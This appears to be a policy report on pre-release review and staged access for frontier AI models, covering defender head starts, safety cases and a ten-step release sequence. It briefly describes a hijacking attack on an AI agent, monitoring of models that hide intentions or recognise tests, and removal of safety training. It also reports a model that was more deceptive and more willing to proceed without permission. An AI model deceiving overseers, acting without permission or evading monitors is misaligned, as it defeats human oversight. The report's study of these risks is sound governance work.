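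Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want each developer to publish in advance what it must complete before taking the next important step. This might include certain tests, a review of serious incidents, and a decision to either resolve or openly accept each known uncertainty. The developer would stop until this work was done. An independent supervisor would track the timing, check whether the developer had met its conditions, and publish any decision to override them.

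In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took about two months to grasp the significance of the first warning signs, even with full access to its own systems.

A developer could publish its clocks and its rule next week without anyone's permission. But Rosenbacke and colleagues don't expect a developer to bind itself alone, because its rivals could continue. They propose a contract that would make the stop binding once an agreed number of developers had signed.

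The proposal is untested, and three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. They concede that companies will try to manipulate the numbers, for example by counting building time from a later start, and that someone must still judge whether the work is complete. Under a completion rule, unlike a deadline, a slow or understaffed reviewer could also hold up a safe model indefinitely. A deadline that officials can extend only if they publish their reasons would limit both problems.

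### A head start for defenders

Waiting can also give defenders time to fix their systems, but only if defenders have the model and attackers do not. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. A developer, a defender and an attacker play over 48 weekly rounds.

1. The developer chooses how many weeks the defender will have the new model before the attacker gets it. It can choose zero, which is an ordinary public release, or keep the model from both of them throughout.
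2. The defender has to find a software flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. It can attempt one step a week, and a better model improves its chances on every step except shipping, which always succeeds.
3. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, which is a working attack. Alternatively, it can wait for the patch and work out the flaw from that.
4. Once the attacker has an exploit, it can do damage every week. The damage shrinks as users install the patch, which takes nine weeks, based on an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw.
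5. The developer's payoff is the defender's result minus a fixed cost for every week of delay.

Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last week, so that each player makes its best choice given what will follow.

The attacker's advantage is that it has fewer steps. If a step succeeds with probability p each week, it takes 1/p weeks on average. With Claude Mythos Preview, the estimated chances are 31% for finding a flaw and 26% for writing an exploit, so the attacker needs about 7.1 weeks (1/0.31 + 1/0.26). The defender needs about 10.2, because it also has to test and ship its patch. The same sum for the older Claude Opus 4.6 allows a comparison of the three policies:

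| Who has the new model | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has an exploit | Who is first, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

These averages leave out the weeks users take to install the patch and the attacker's option of studying it. The full game includes both and gives a similar result. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's overall result hardly changed. When only the defender had Mythos Preview, the frequency fell to 0.26.

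For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the developer's best choice was to give defenders a head start of 12 weeks when the game included one flaw and 24 weeks when it included two. Anthropic's restricted release gave defenders such a head start. Landolt and colleagues cite Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

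### What the 80–95% result is worth

Nobody has measured the weekly chances of success in the game, so Landolt and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.1, estimate them in the roles of five experts: a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat analyst and a compliance officer. In each role, GPT-5.1 was given the same benchmark results and system cards and rated the same five AI models, which did not include itself.

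Landolt and colleagues then allowed for error in the estimates. For each of the four steps from one model to the next, they drew 150 random sets of probabilities around the panel's averages, with a spread based on how much the five experts disagreed, and solved the game again for each set. Giving defenders the model first was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of these draws, depending on the step, with the highest share for the move to Mythos Preview.

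The result shows that the conclusion does not depend on the exact estimates. It does not mean that early access for defenders has an 80–95% chance of being the best policy in the real world. Five roles played by one model probably share many errors, so their disagreement may understate the true uncertainty. The draws also vary only the estimated chances, and all of them assume that the attacker cannot get a comparable model during the head start, whether through a leak or from a rival.

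The length of the head start is even less certain, because it depends on a penalty for delay that Landolt and colleagues chose rather than measured. At their penalty of 0.05 units a week, a 24-week wait subtracts 1.2 units and improves the defender's result by 3.48. At 0.15 units a week, the same wait would subtract 3.6 units, more than the defender gains. The best head start gets shorter as the penalty rises, though Landolt and colleagues found that some head start was still best at every penalty they examined for this step.

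The case for giving defenders a head start is therefore stronger than the case for any particular number of weeks. This case applies to cyber capabilities, where defenders can use the same model to fix the vulnerabilities that attackers would exploit. A head start helps much less against a biological threat if defenders have no equivalent of a software patch.

### Which actors a delay holds back

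Attackers may not need the model that a developer is withholding. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey examines what happens when people can get a substitute by stealing a model, copying its abilities from a hosted service or downloading a rival's open weights. The model has three groups:

- Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, actively look for substitutes.
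- Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.
- Defenders are spread across many organisations, and some have few resources.

In the baseline case, sophisticated attackers wait an average of about 1.05 years for a substitute for the withheld model, and defenders wait about 1.43 years. Withholding the model therefore delays defenders longer, on average, than it delays the most dangerous attackers.

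If waiting times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−t/T), where T is the group's average wait. After one year, that chance is about 39% for sophisticated attackers and 50% for defenders. Most opportunistic attackers would still have no substitute, so a public release helps them most. Delaying the release of open weights therefore works mainly by holding back opportunistic attackers, and its value depends heavily on how much harm they could do.

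Commey then compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for defenders followed by open weights, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with few restrictions. Each policy's welfare score combines benefits, attacks, misuse and the harm from being unable to recall the weights. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate open weights with safeguards scored best in 43.6%, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and immediate open weights with few restrictions in 6.8%.

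These percentages depend on the assumptions and are not probabilities. Controlled access came first in 32.3% of cases when Commey widened the range of assumptions and in 7.7% when he narrowed it. The effect of each input is more informative. Controlled access came first in 25.3% of cases where sophisticated attackers were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% where they were fastest. It came first in 2.5% of cases where opportunistic misuse did the least harm and 38.2% where it did the most. Substitutes weaken the case for withholding a model, but a high risk of opportunistic misuse can outweigh that.

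Evidence on real substitutes is limited. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months. On these figures, a 12-week head start would usually end before a comparable open-weight model appeared, but a 24-week one might not, since four months is only about 17 weeks. Commey warns that we cannot infer from a gap between release dates how long a particular attacker needs to get a model and put it to use.

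### When waiting helps, and when a rival removes the benefit

A head start helps only if defenders finish protecting themselves before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability of this as

P = d/(d + s) × (1 − e^(−(d + s)w)),

where d is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, s is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes, and w is the length of the head start.

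In an invented example, defenders need 30 days on average and attackers need 365, so d is 1/30 per day and s is 1/365 per day. The developer gives defenders the model 60 days before everyone else. The first part of the formula is 0.92 and the second is 0.89, so the chance that defenders finish in time is about 82%. If finishing in time prevents 100 units of damage and each day of waiting loses 0.5 units, the expected benefit is 82 units, the loss is 30, and the net benefit of waiting is 52.

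If a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model on day 10, attackers can download it immediately, so the defenders' head start lasts 10 days whatever the developer does. The chance that defenders finish in time falls to 28%.

| | No rival | Rival on day 10, developer waits 60 days | Rival on day 10, developer releases too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that defenders finish in time | 82% | 28% | 28% |
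| Expected benefit | 82 | 28 | 28 |
| Cost of waiting | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Net result | +52 | −2 | +23 |

Waiting past day 10 adds to the losses from delay without extending the head start. If the rival had published before the 60 days began, there would have been no head start. A developer should therefore reconsider a delay when a substitute appears.

A rival's release should not automatically end the delay, because the rival's model may not be an adequate substitute for everyone. For example, a state agency could arrange the hardware needed to run Kimi K3 more easily than an opportunistic criminal could. A rival's release of a good hacking model would also be no reason to stop reviewers who were still checking whether the developer's own model could help someone make a biological weapon.

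How fast defenders install patches matters as much as how long the wait is. In Commey's baseline, defenders take about 146 days on average to patch, and head starts of 14, 30 and 90 days succeed about 9%, 18% and 42% of the time. Funding help for defenders to install patches could be worth more than extra weeks of secrecy.

The government has the model before its partners do, so the 30 days in the executive order are not a head start of this kind. Officials may find flaws and warn the owners of vulnerable systems, but hospitals and banks cannot use the model themselves until the partner stage begins. Reviewers could keep testing a model for general release during that stage, so customers would not have to wait for the review and the partner stage one after the other.

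### Who pays for the wait

While they wait, most customers lose only the difference between the new model and the one they already have. That may be very little for someone who writes emails, but it could be a lot for a company that planned a product around the new model. TechTarget advises technology executives to allow for slower releases in their plans, and says the voluntary process may be compulsory in practice for firms with government contracts.

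Defenders without early access may lose more. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to roughly 20 partners, becoming the first American company to launch a frontier model under a government-managed access list, according to The Next Web (2026). Security teams outside the list had to keep using older tools. If the partners fixed their systems first, attackers might have turned to organisations that were still exposed.

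To reduce this problem, section 2 of the executive order requires officials to issue guidance to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models "where appropriate". But a small hospital also needs someone who can use the model and install the fixes. Because early access alone doesn't protect anyone, Commey would judge a head start by results such as tested patches and protected systems.

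Foreign defenders could wait even longer. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that the 90-day draft left it unclear whether developers could share a model with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests. If two governments each took 30 days, the wait would be 60 days if they tested one after the other, or 30 if they tested at the same time.

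Early access is valuable, so choosing who gets it is a form of power. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the government's role in selecting partners could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A company denied early access could lose customers to competitors with better tools, even if its own security was good.

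Smaller AI developers also find a review harder to afford, because much of its cost is fixed. A $2 million review would cost 0.02% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 10% for one with revenue of $20 million. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest shared review services and rules that depend on what a model can do, but accept that these would only narrow the gap. A small developer with one product may also run out of money during a delay that would barely affect a large company.

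A developer's choice of how long to wait is a poor guide to what is best for everyone else. Commey points out that a company may keep a model restricted for too long because controlled access protects its subscription income, or publish the weights too early because the harm from misuse falls on other people. Landolt and colleagues also expect that a developer may give defenders a shorter head start than society would want, since the developer pays for the delay while defenders receive much of the benefit.

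## A release sequence that closes the gap

Reviewers can finish before customers get a model only if the developer plans for the review early. A workable plan has ten steps, starting with a trigger that the developer sets before it knows what the model can do and ending with a new review whenever the model changes significantly. Published proposals or current practice support most of the individual steps, but no published proposal contains the whole sequence. The order of the steps, the conditions for moving from one to the next, and the rules for hard cases are this report's synthesis.

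### Where staged access comes from

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, trace the idea of opening a model in stages to Irene Solaiman and Toby Shevlane. Solaiman described release as a gradient from a fully closed model, through gradual release and hosted access, to downloadable weights and full openness, with the developer giving up some control at each step. Shevlane proposed structured access, in which people use a model through an interface the developer controls, so the developer can set rules, watch for misuse and cut people off.

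Both ideas leave the choice to the developer. Toh and Jain want regulators to administer access instead, and to base it on what people need a model for:

| Tier | Purpose | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Education and AI literacy | Broad, even anonymous | Open |
| 2 | Research, development and experiments | Registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises | Open or gated |
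| 3 | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations, with logging and revocation | Not published |

A model's tier would depend on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and safety record. If these factors point to different tiers, the highest would apply. Until the developer has shown that the model is safe, it would get the narrowest access in its tier or move up a tier.

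That default is useful because a developer whose review is unfinished can offer less access to its model, which gives it a reason to help the reviewers finish. The tiers are harder to apply, since one general-purpose model can both tutor students and find software flaws. Toh and Jain would also restrict every model near the frontier to vetted organisations. The ten-step sequence keeps their default but allows public release of a hosted frontier model once a review and the model's safeguards support it.

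### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For example, a developer might claim that a model in training cannot reach the internet, and support this with the network's design and the results of the developer's own attempts to break out of it. Reviewers could then challenge the weakest part of the argument, which is harder to do with a list of test scores.

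*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to keep the arguments rigorous.

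The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical guidelines. Developers would use checkpoints from the training run to attack their own isolated test environments, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can edit. They would also measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. Automated graders would not see a model's reasoning, because a model rewarded for its reasoning during training might learn to hide its intentions.

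According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines would have several senior managers, such as a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review a run's safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

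An individual veto is stricter than OpenAI's release process, in which the chief executive makes the final decision. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and everyone with a veto works for the company. OpenAI's separate plan for outside evaluators fills part of this gap. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that outsiders would examine safety cases for training, internal deployment and external deployment, and that their work could take weeks or months. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wrote that the training proposal might not be enough but would be a very large improvement if fully implemented.

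By November, OpenAI had a similar rule for moving between stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves from internal use to outside customers. Independent reviews would fit naturally at both points, though the rule requires only the company's own.

### The ten steps

| Step | Who acts | What must exist before the next step | Published support |
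|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set a trigger | Developer | A published result that will start the review | OpenAI's thresholds |
| 2. Review before wide internal use | Reviewers inside the company | Findings on containment, monitoring and permissions | Charnock and colleagues; SB 53 in part |
| 3. Fix the checkpoint and scope | Developer and reviewers | An identified version, a list of questions, and agreed terms and dates | Charnock and colleagues; OpenAI's plan for outside evaluators |
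| 4. Disclose in confidence | Developer | Working access for reviewers, and warnings to affected defenders | OpenAI's work with CAISI |
| 5. Repair and retest | Developer repairs, reviewers retest | Results for the repaired version | OpenAI's practice; the independent retest is a synthesis |
| 6. Decide in writing | A named executive | An answer to every serious finding | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
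| 7. Publish | Developer and reviewers | The system card and the reviewers' own statement, on the same day | Charnock and colleagues on reports; the shared date is a synthesis |
| 8. Open limited access | Developer | Evidence from known users | Solaiman and Shevlane |
| 9. Widen access | The same executive | Proof that the published conditions hold | Toh and Jain in part |
| 10. Review changes | Developer reports, reviewers test | Findings on the changed version before customers get it | Charnock and colleagues; SB 53 in part |

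### Before the full review begins

A developer that chooses its trigger after seeing the results can pick one that its model doesn't meet. OpenAI avoids this by setting its High and Critical thresholds before the model exists. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company proposed thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing one, and the first would concern whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

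OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is based on how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers can calculate it throughout training with little extra compute, so it could give reviewers early notice. But reviewers can't tell from a good perplexity score whether a model can break into a hospital's network. They could sensibly use perplexity to decide when to prepare, and a test of dangerous capabilities to decide when to start the review. The review would also start if a developer could not rule out such a capability.

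The review before wide internal use can be short, because it mainly concerns whether the company can contain and monitor the model. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), large developers' frameworks must already cover a review of risk assessments and safeguards before extensive internal use, but the developer can carry out that review itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to internal models only where the risk comes from a model getting round oversight. For Astra, OpenAI added a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment, but this too was the company's own test.

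Some failures will appear only when staff use the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access. Internal use should therefore grow gradually even after a successful review.

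Monitoring also costs money. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the model use it covers. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

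For the full review, the developer gives outside reviewers one identified checkpoint and agrees in advance what they will examine, how long they will have and what it may redact. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would save time, as Charnock and colleagues suggest. Because reviewers may discover something outside the agreed scope, the agreement could reserve a fifth of their time for questions they choose during the review.

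### From a finding to a written decision

The developer next shares the model with reviewers in confidence and warns the people whose systems it could harm. The owner of a vulnerable product needs the details of the vulnerability, while a hospital that uses the product may need only instructions for protecting itself.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example of how this can work. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two new flaws that might have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate its user on other websites. It at first thought nobody could exploit them, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent in an attack that worked about half the time.

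CAISI first concluded that the flaws were harmless and changed its view only after investigating further, which is a reason to give reviewers time to follow up. It attacked the product after release. The sequence would move that work before release, when the developer can still repair the product without exposing customers.

After a repair, reviewers should repeat the failed test and add variations on it, in case the developer has fixed only the example they reported. They should also repeat some tests the model passed, because a repair can make something else worse. If the model fails again, the developer can start another round or drop the version. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, but hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes.

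A named executive then decides whether to go ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the company to record this decision before acting on it. The record covers who supplied the evidence, who made the decision, who challenged it and what they said, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. The challenger's pay must not depend on the release. An executive who overrides a warning has to answer it in writing.

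The simplest format for a release is a list of the reviewers' serious findings with the executive's answer beside each. The executive must say, with reasons, whether the company has fixed the problem, accepts the remaining risk, or disputes the finding.

Companies have a reason to avoid such candour. In November, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents of loss of control. A company's lawyers might worry that a written list of accepted risks would help the plaintiff in such a case. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly answer this objection by separating the decision from its outcome. An executive who disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings could use the record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly. A court might not accept that defence, so the protection would be stronger if lawmakers wrote it into law.

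### Publication and staged access

The company publishes its system card on the same day as a statement written by the reviewers. The reviewers can keep it short, but they need to say which version they tested, how much time and access they had, which questions they didn't finish, and whether the company's answers and redactions affect their conclusions. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the law lets developers redact trade secrets and sensitive information from their transparency reports.

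Both documents should describe tests in the same format so that readers can compare them. Readers often lack even basic information. Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation in their reporting scheme.

Limited access begins after publication, so the first customers can read the findings before they use the model. The company also publishes its conditions for widening access, such as no unresolved serious findings, a minimum period without a serious incident, and enough time for affected organisations to install patches. Without stated conditions, a company could keep a profitable preview limited indefinitely, or widen access early because of a rival's launch. The company should also name a date by which it will either widen access or explain why it has not.

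### When the reviewer is late

De Mooy's proposal would let a developer release its model once the government's review deadline passes. This protects companies from slow officials but can put an unreviewed model on sale. Rosenbacke and colleagues would make the developer wait until the review is complete, which protects customers but could delay a safe model if the reviewer is understaffed.

OpenAI's policy proposals tend to favour the developer. Thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* explains that the company supports mandatory evaluation of the most capable models by CAISI, but wants CAISI to recommend safeguards and leave the release decision to others. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the international standards OpenAI proposes would not automatically create mandatory pre-release reviews either. Under these proposals,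 a late review would not delay a launch unless the company chose to wait.

A better rule would depend on who caused the delay. The reviewers' time starts when they have working access and pauses whenever they are waiting for something from the developer. If they still miss the deadline, they get one extension of ten business days and publish the reason. After that, the developer may open limited access if it lists the unfinished questions. It may not make the model generally available until every capability that met the trigger has been reviewed, but it can ask another qualified reviewer to finish the work.

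If reviewers are late, the rule lets preview customers use the model before the review is finished, because the developer knows who these customers are and can still cut off their access. If the unfinished part of the review concerns something one user could turn into a mass-casualty weapon, even the preview should wait.

### How much may change after the review

A strict rule would let the developer release only the exact version that reviewers tested. The case for this rule is that a later version of a reviewed model can behave worse. thezvi quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to go ahead without permission. But if every change required a full new review, developers would have a reason to leave known flaws unfixed.

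A compromise would match the new review to the change:

| Change | Example | New review |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tightens a safeguard | A filter blocks a newly discovered jailbreak | None, but the developer tells the reviewers |
| The model behaves differently or can reach more | More post-training, new tools or longer unsupervised tasks | Reviewers repeat an agreed set of tests before release |
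| The model becomes much more capable, or the developer gives up control | A new capability threshold, weaker safeguards or published weights | Full review |

California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but Inside Global Tech notes that large developers define that term in their own frameworks. Toh and Jain's autonomy scale offers a criterion that outsiders could check. At level 0, a model only answers prompts. At level 2, it carries out plans with human checkpoints, and at level 3, it works for long periods with authority to act. At level 4, it can acquire resources or change its own deployment. A model that moves up a level would need at least the tests in the middle row.

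Small changes can add up to a large one, so reviewers should regularly compare the current version with the one they first tested, perhaps every 90 days, even if no single change was big enough to need a review.

### When a finding is itself dangerous

If reviewers publish every detail, other experts can check their work but criminals can copy it, while publishing nothing may lead customers to think that the reviewers found nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose withholding the dangerous content but always disclosing that the record exists. The company would give a reason and a time limit for anything it withheld, and an independent supervisor would read the full version.

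Reviewers can usually publish an outline of a software flaw after it is repaired. OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT Agent flaws did this, describing what an attacker might have gained and how often the attack worked. A biological finding may never be safe to publish in detail, because the human body can't be patched like software. The reviewers could still state that the model provides serious help with biological weapons, how well the safeguards stop it, and whether they consider the release justified.

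Even a general statement may reveal to a rival or a terrorist group that a method exists. If a short description would point to the method, the public could learn only that a serious biological finding exists and who has read the full report. This should be rare, because customers would have to trust that reader's judgement.

### Open weights

Toh and Jain list several benefits of open weights: private use, adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research and less dependence on a few companies. They also cite a 2024 US government report that found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time but recommended preparing to act as capabilities grew.

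One argument against publishing frontier weights is that a review of the original model does not cover modified copies. Researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing power. If almost anyone can remove the safeguards, a test with the safeguards on reveals little about the versions people will soon be using.

Reviewers can reduce this problem by modifying the model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This gives a rough idea of the worst version a capable user could make today, but not of what people could make with next year's tools. Toh and Jain would keep frontier weights private. The sequence would instead make publishing the weights a separate, final step, with its own full review of the model without safeguards. If that version met a trigger, the developer would keep the weights private until reviewers concluded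 that publishing them would add little to what attackers could already get. This rule would delay some beneficial uses, but the developer can't correct a mistake after publishing the weights.

### Reviewers for small developers

A small company may be unable to afford a full review, and reviewers may prefer better-known clients. Exempting small companies would solve that, but it would also exempt a small team that had stripped the safeguards from a powerful open model.

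Cheap screening can separate most of these cases. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, begins with low-cost evaluations. A company whose model scored well below the trigger could stop there. One that had adapted an already reviewed model might need a review only of its changes.

If the score came close to the trigger, a common fund or a public body would assign a reviewer, in response to Brundage and colleagues' concern about auditors' dependence. The large developers would pay most of the cost. They might object to funding a competitor's review, but a disaster caused by a small company's model could damage the whole industry, including them. If no reviewer were available within 20 business days, the developer could open limited access but not publish the weights. This rule is stricter than Europe's code, which lets a developer proceed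 after an adequate search if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

### A worked release

Suppose a developer plans to offer a hosted model to the public. The developer has published its trigger, and reviewers with prepared tests are already under contract. The numbers in this example are invented, except the 28 days for the full review, which come from the AEF-1 standard.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
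| 0 | The developer's tests show that the model meets the cyber trigger |
| 1–6 | Reviewers inside the company examine containment and monitoring |
| 7 | Wide internal use begins |
| 8 | Reviewers receive version A for 28 days |
| 22 | Reviewers get past the filters and build a working attack on hospital software |
| 23 | The developer warns the software's maker in confidence and restricts internal use |
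| 33 | The developer delivers a repaired version B |
| 36 | Reviewers finish their original tests on version A |
| 44 | The software's maker releases a patch |
| 46 | Reviewers finish retesting version B |
| 49 | The executive signs the written decision |
| 51 | The developer and reviewers publish |
| 52 | Forty organisations, including hospitals, get access |
| 73 | General availability begins |

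The reviewers found the attack by splitting it into requests that each looked harmless. In response, the developer trained the model further and built a filter that checks the whole conversation. Because of the extra training, the reviewers repeated a sample of their other tests as well as the failed one.

The executive's published conditions for general availability were 21 days of limited access without a serious incident and 28 days since the patch came out. The patch condition was met on day 72 and the limited-access condition on day 73. Some hospitals would still not have installed the patch, and the written decision should include that fact.

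The gap formula gives 46 − 52 = −6 for preview customers, so there is no gap for them, and there is none for the public either. Staff began using the model on day 7, after a review of containment but 39 days before reviewers finished assessing its potential for misuse. The sequence permits this gap because staff work under monitoring and the company can withdraw the model from them at once.

The serious finding added only ten days to the schedule, because most of the repair took place while reviewers were running other tests. Without the finding, the executive could have decided on day 39 and opened the preview on day 42. If reviewers had found the attack on day 35 and the repair had still taken 11 days, the retest would have ended on day 56 and the finding would have added 20 days. Reviewers should therefore test the most dangerous capability first.

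The full sequence still gets the model to customers 43 days later than the first section's original plan, which released it on day 30. That delay is 88% of the seven weeks for which a leading model typically stays ahead. The preview accounts for 21 of the 43 days and the serious finding for ten. A developer whose model would give defenders no head start could justify a shorter preview, but it would still have to wait for the review.

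Suppose that on day 120 the developer wants to let the model work unsupervised for eight hours at a time. This would raise the model's autonomy level, so reviewers spend ten days repeating the agreed tests. Customers keep using the existing version in the meantime.

### Four releases compared with the sequence

GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 each had a different release sequence. Where the table has "unknown", the developer may have done the step in private.

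| Step | GPT-5.6 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | In place at OpenAI; government criteria unfinished | Company framework in place; no published government standard | In place | Unknown |
| 2. Review before wide internal use | Unknown | Unknown | The company's own test; independent review unknown | Unknown |
| 3. Fixed checkpoint and scope | Unknown | Unknown | Partial: SecureBio lost time and narrowed its scope | Unknown |
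| 4. Confidential disclosure | OpenAI told the government before the preview | Unknown | Done for reviewers and some software maintainers | Unknown |
| 5. Repair and retest | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI fixed jailbreaks; full independent retest unknown | Unknown |
| 6. Written decision | No public answer to CAISI's findings known | No public answer to reviewers' findings known | Partial: a general judgement that safeguards were adequate | Unknown |
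| 7. Card with reviewers' statement | No CAISI statement known | Unknown | Late: the UK institute's report followed 25 days after the rollout began | Unknown |
| 8. Limited access | Early: CAISI was still testing | None known before public release | Early: some reviews were unfinished | None known before hosted access |
| 9. Wider access on stated conditions | Conditions not public | Withdrawn, then allowed again, without published conditions | No published conditions known | Weights followed after 11 days; conditions unknown |
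| 10. Review of changes | Unknown | Unknown | The UK institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 | Unknown |

If CAISI had done its further tests of GPT-5.6 before the preview, the public could still have had the model on about the same date. The roughly 20 preview partners would have waited up to 12 days longer, and OpenAI would have lost some of their early feedback.

The government's action on Fable 5 shows why officials should also have to write down their reasons. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who said almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the action. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on the model and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. He may have been wrong, or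 officials may have had other evidence, but they had published no finding that he could respond to.

Astra's release came closest to following the full sequence, and OpenAI could have completed more of it with little delay. If OpenAI had given reviewers a checkpoint on 7 August, by which time it had determined that Astra might be Critical, a 28-day review would have ended on 4 September, one day after the rollout began. Testing the final safeguards and responding to the findings would have taken longer, but reviewers would have had weeks instead of days to measure what the model could do.

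The public record doesn't show whether anyone outside Moonshot reviewed Kimi K3 before release. If nobody had, Moonshot's last chance to wait for a review was 27 July, when it published the weights.
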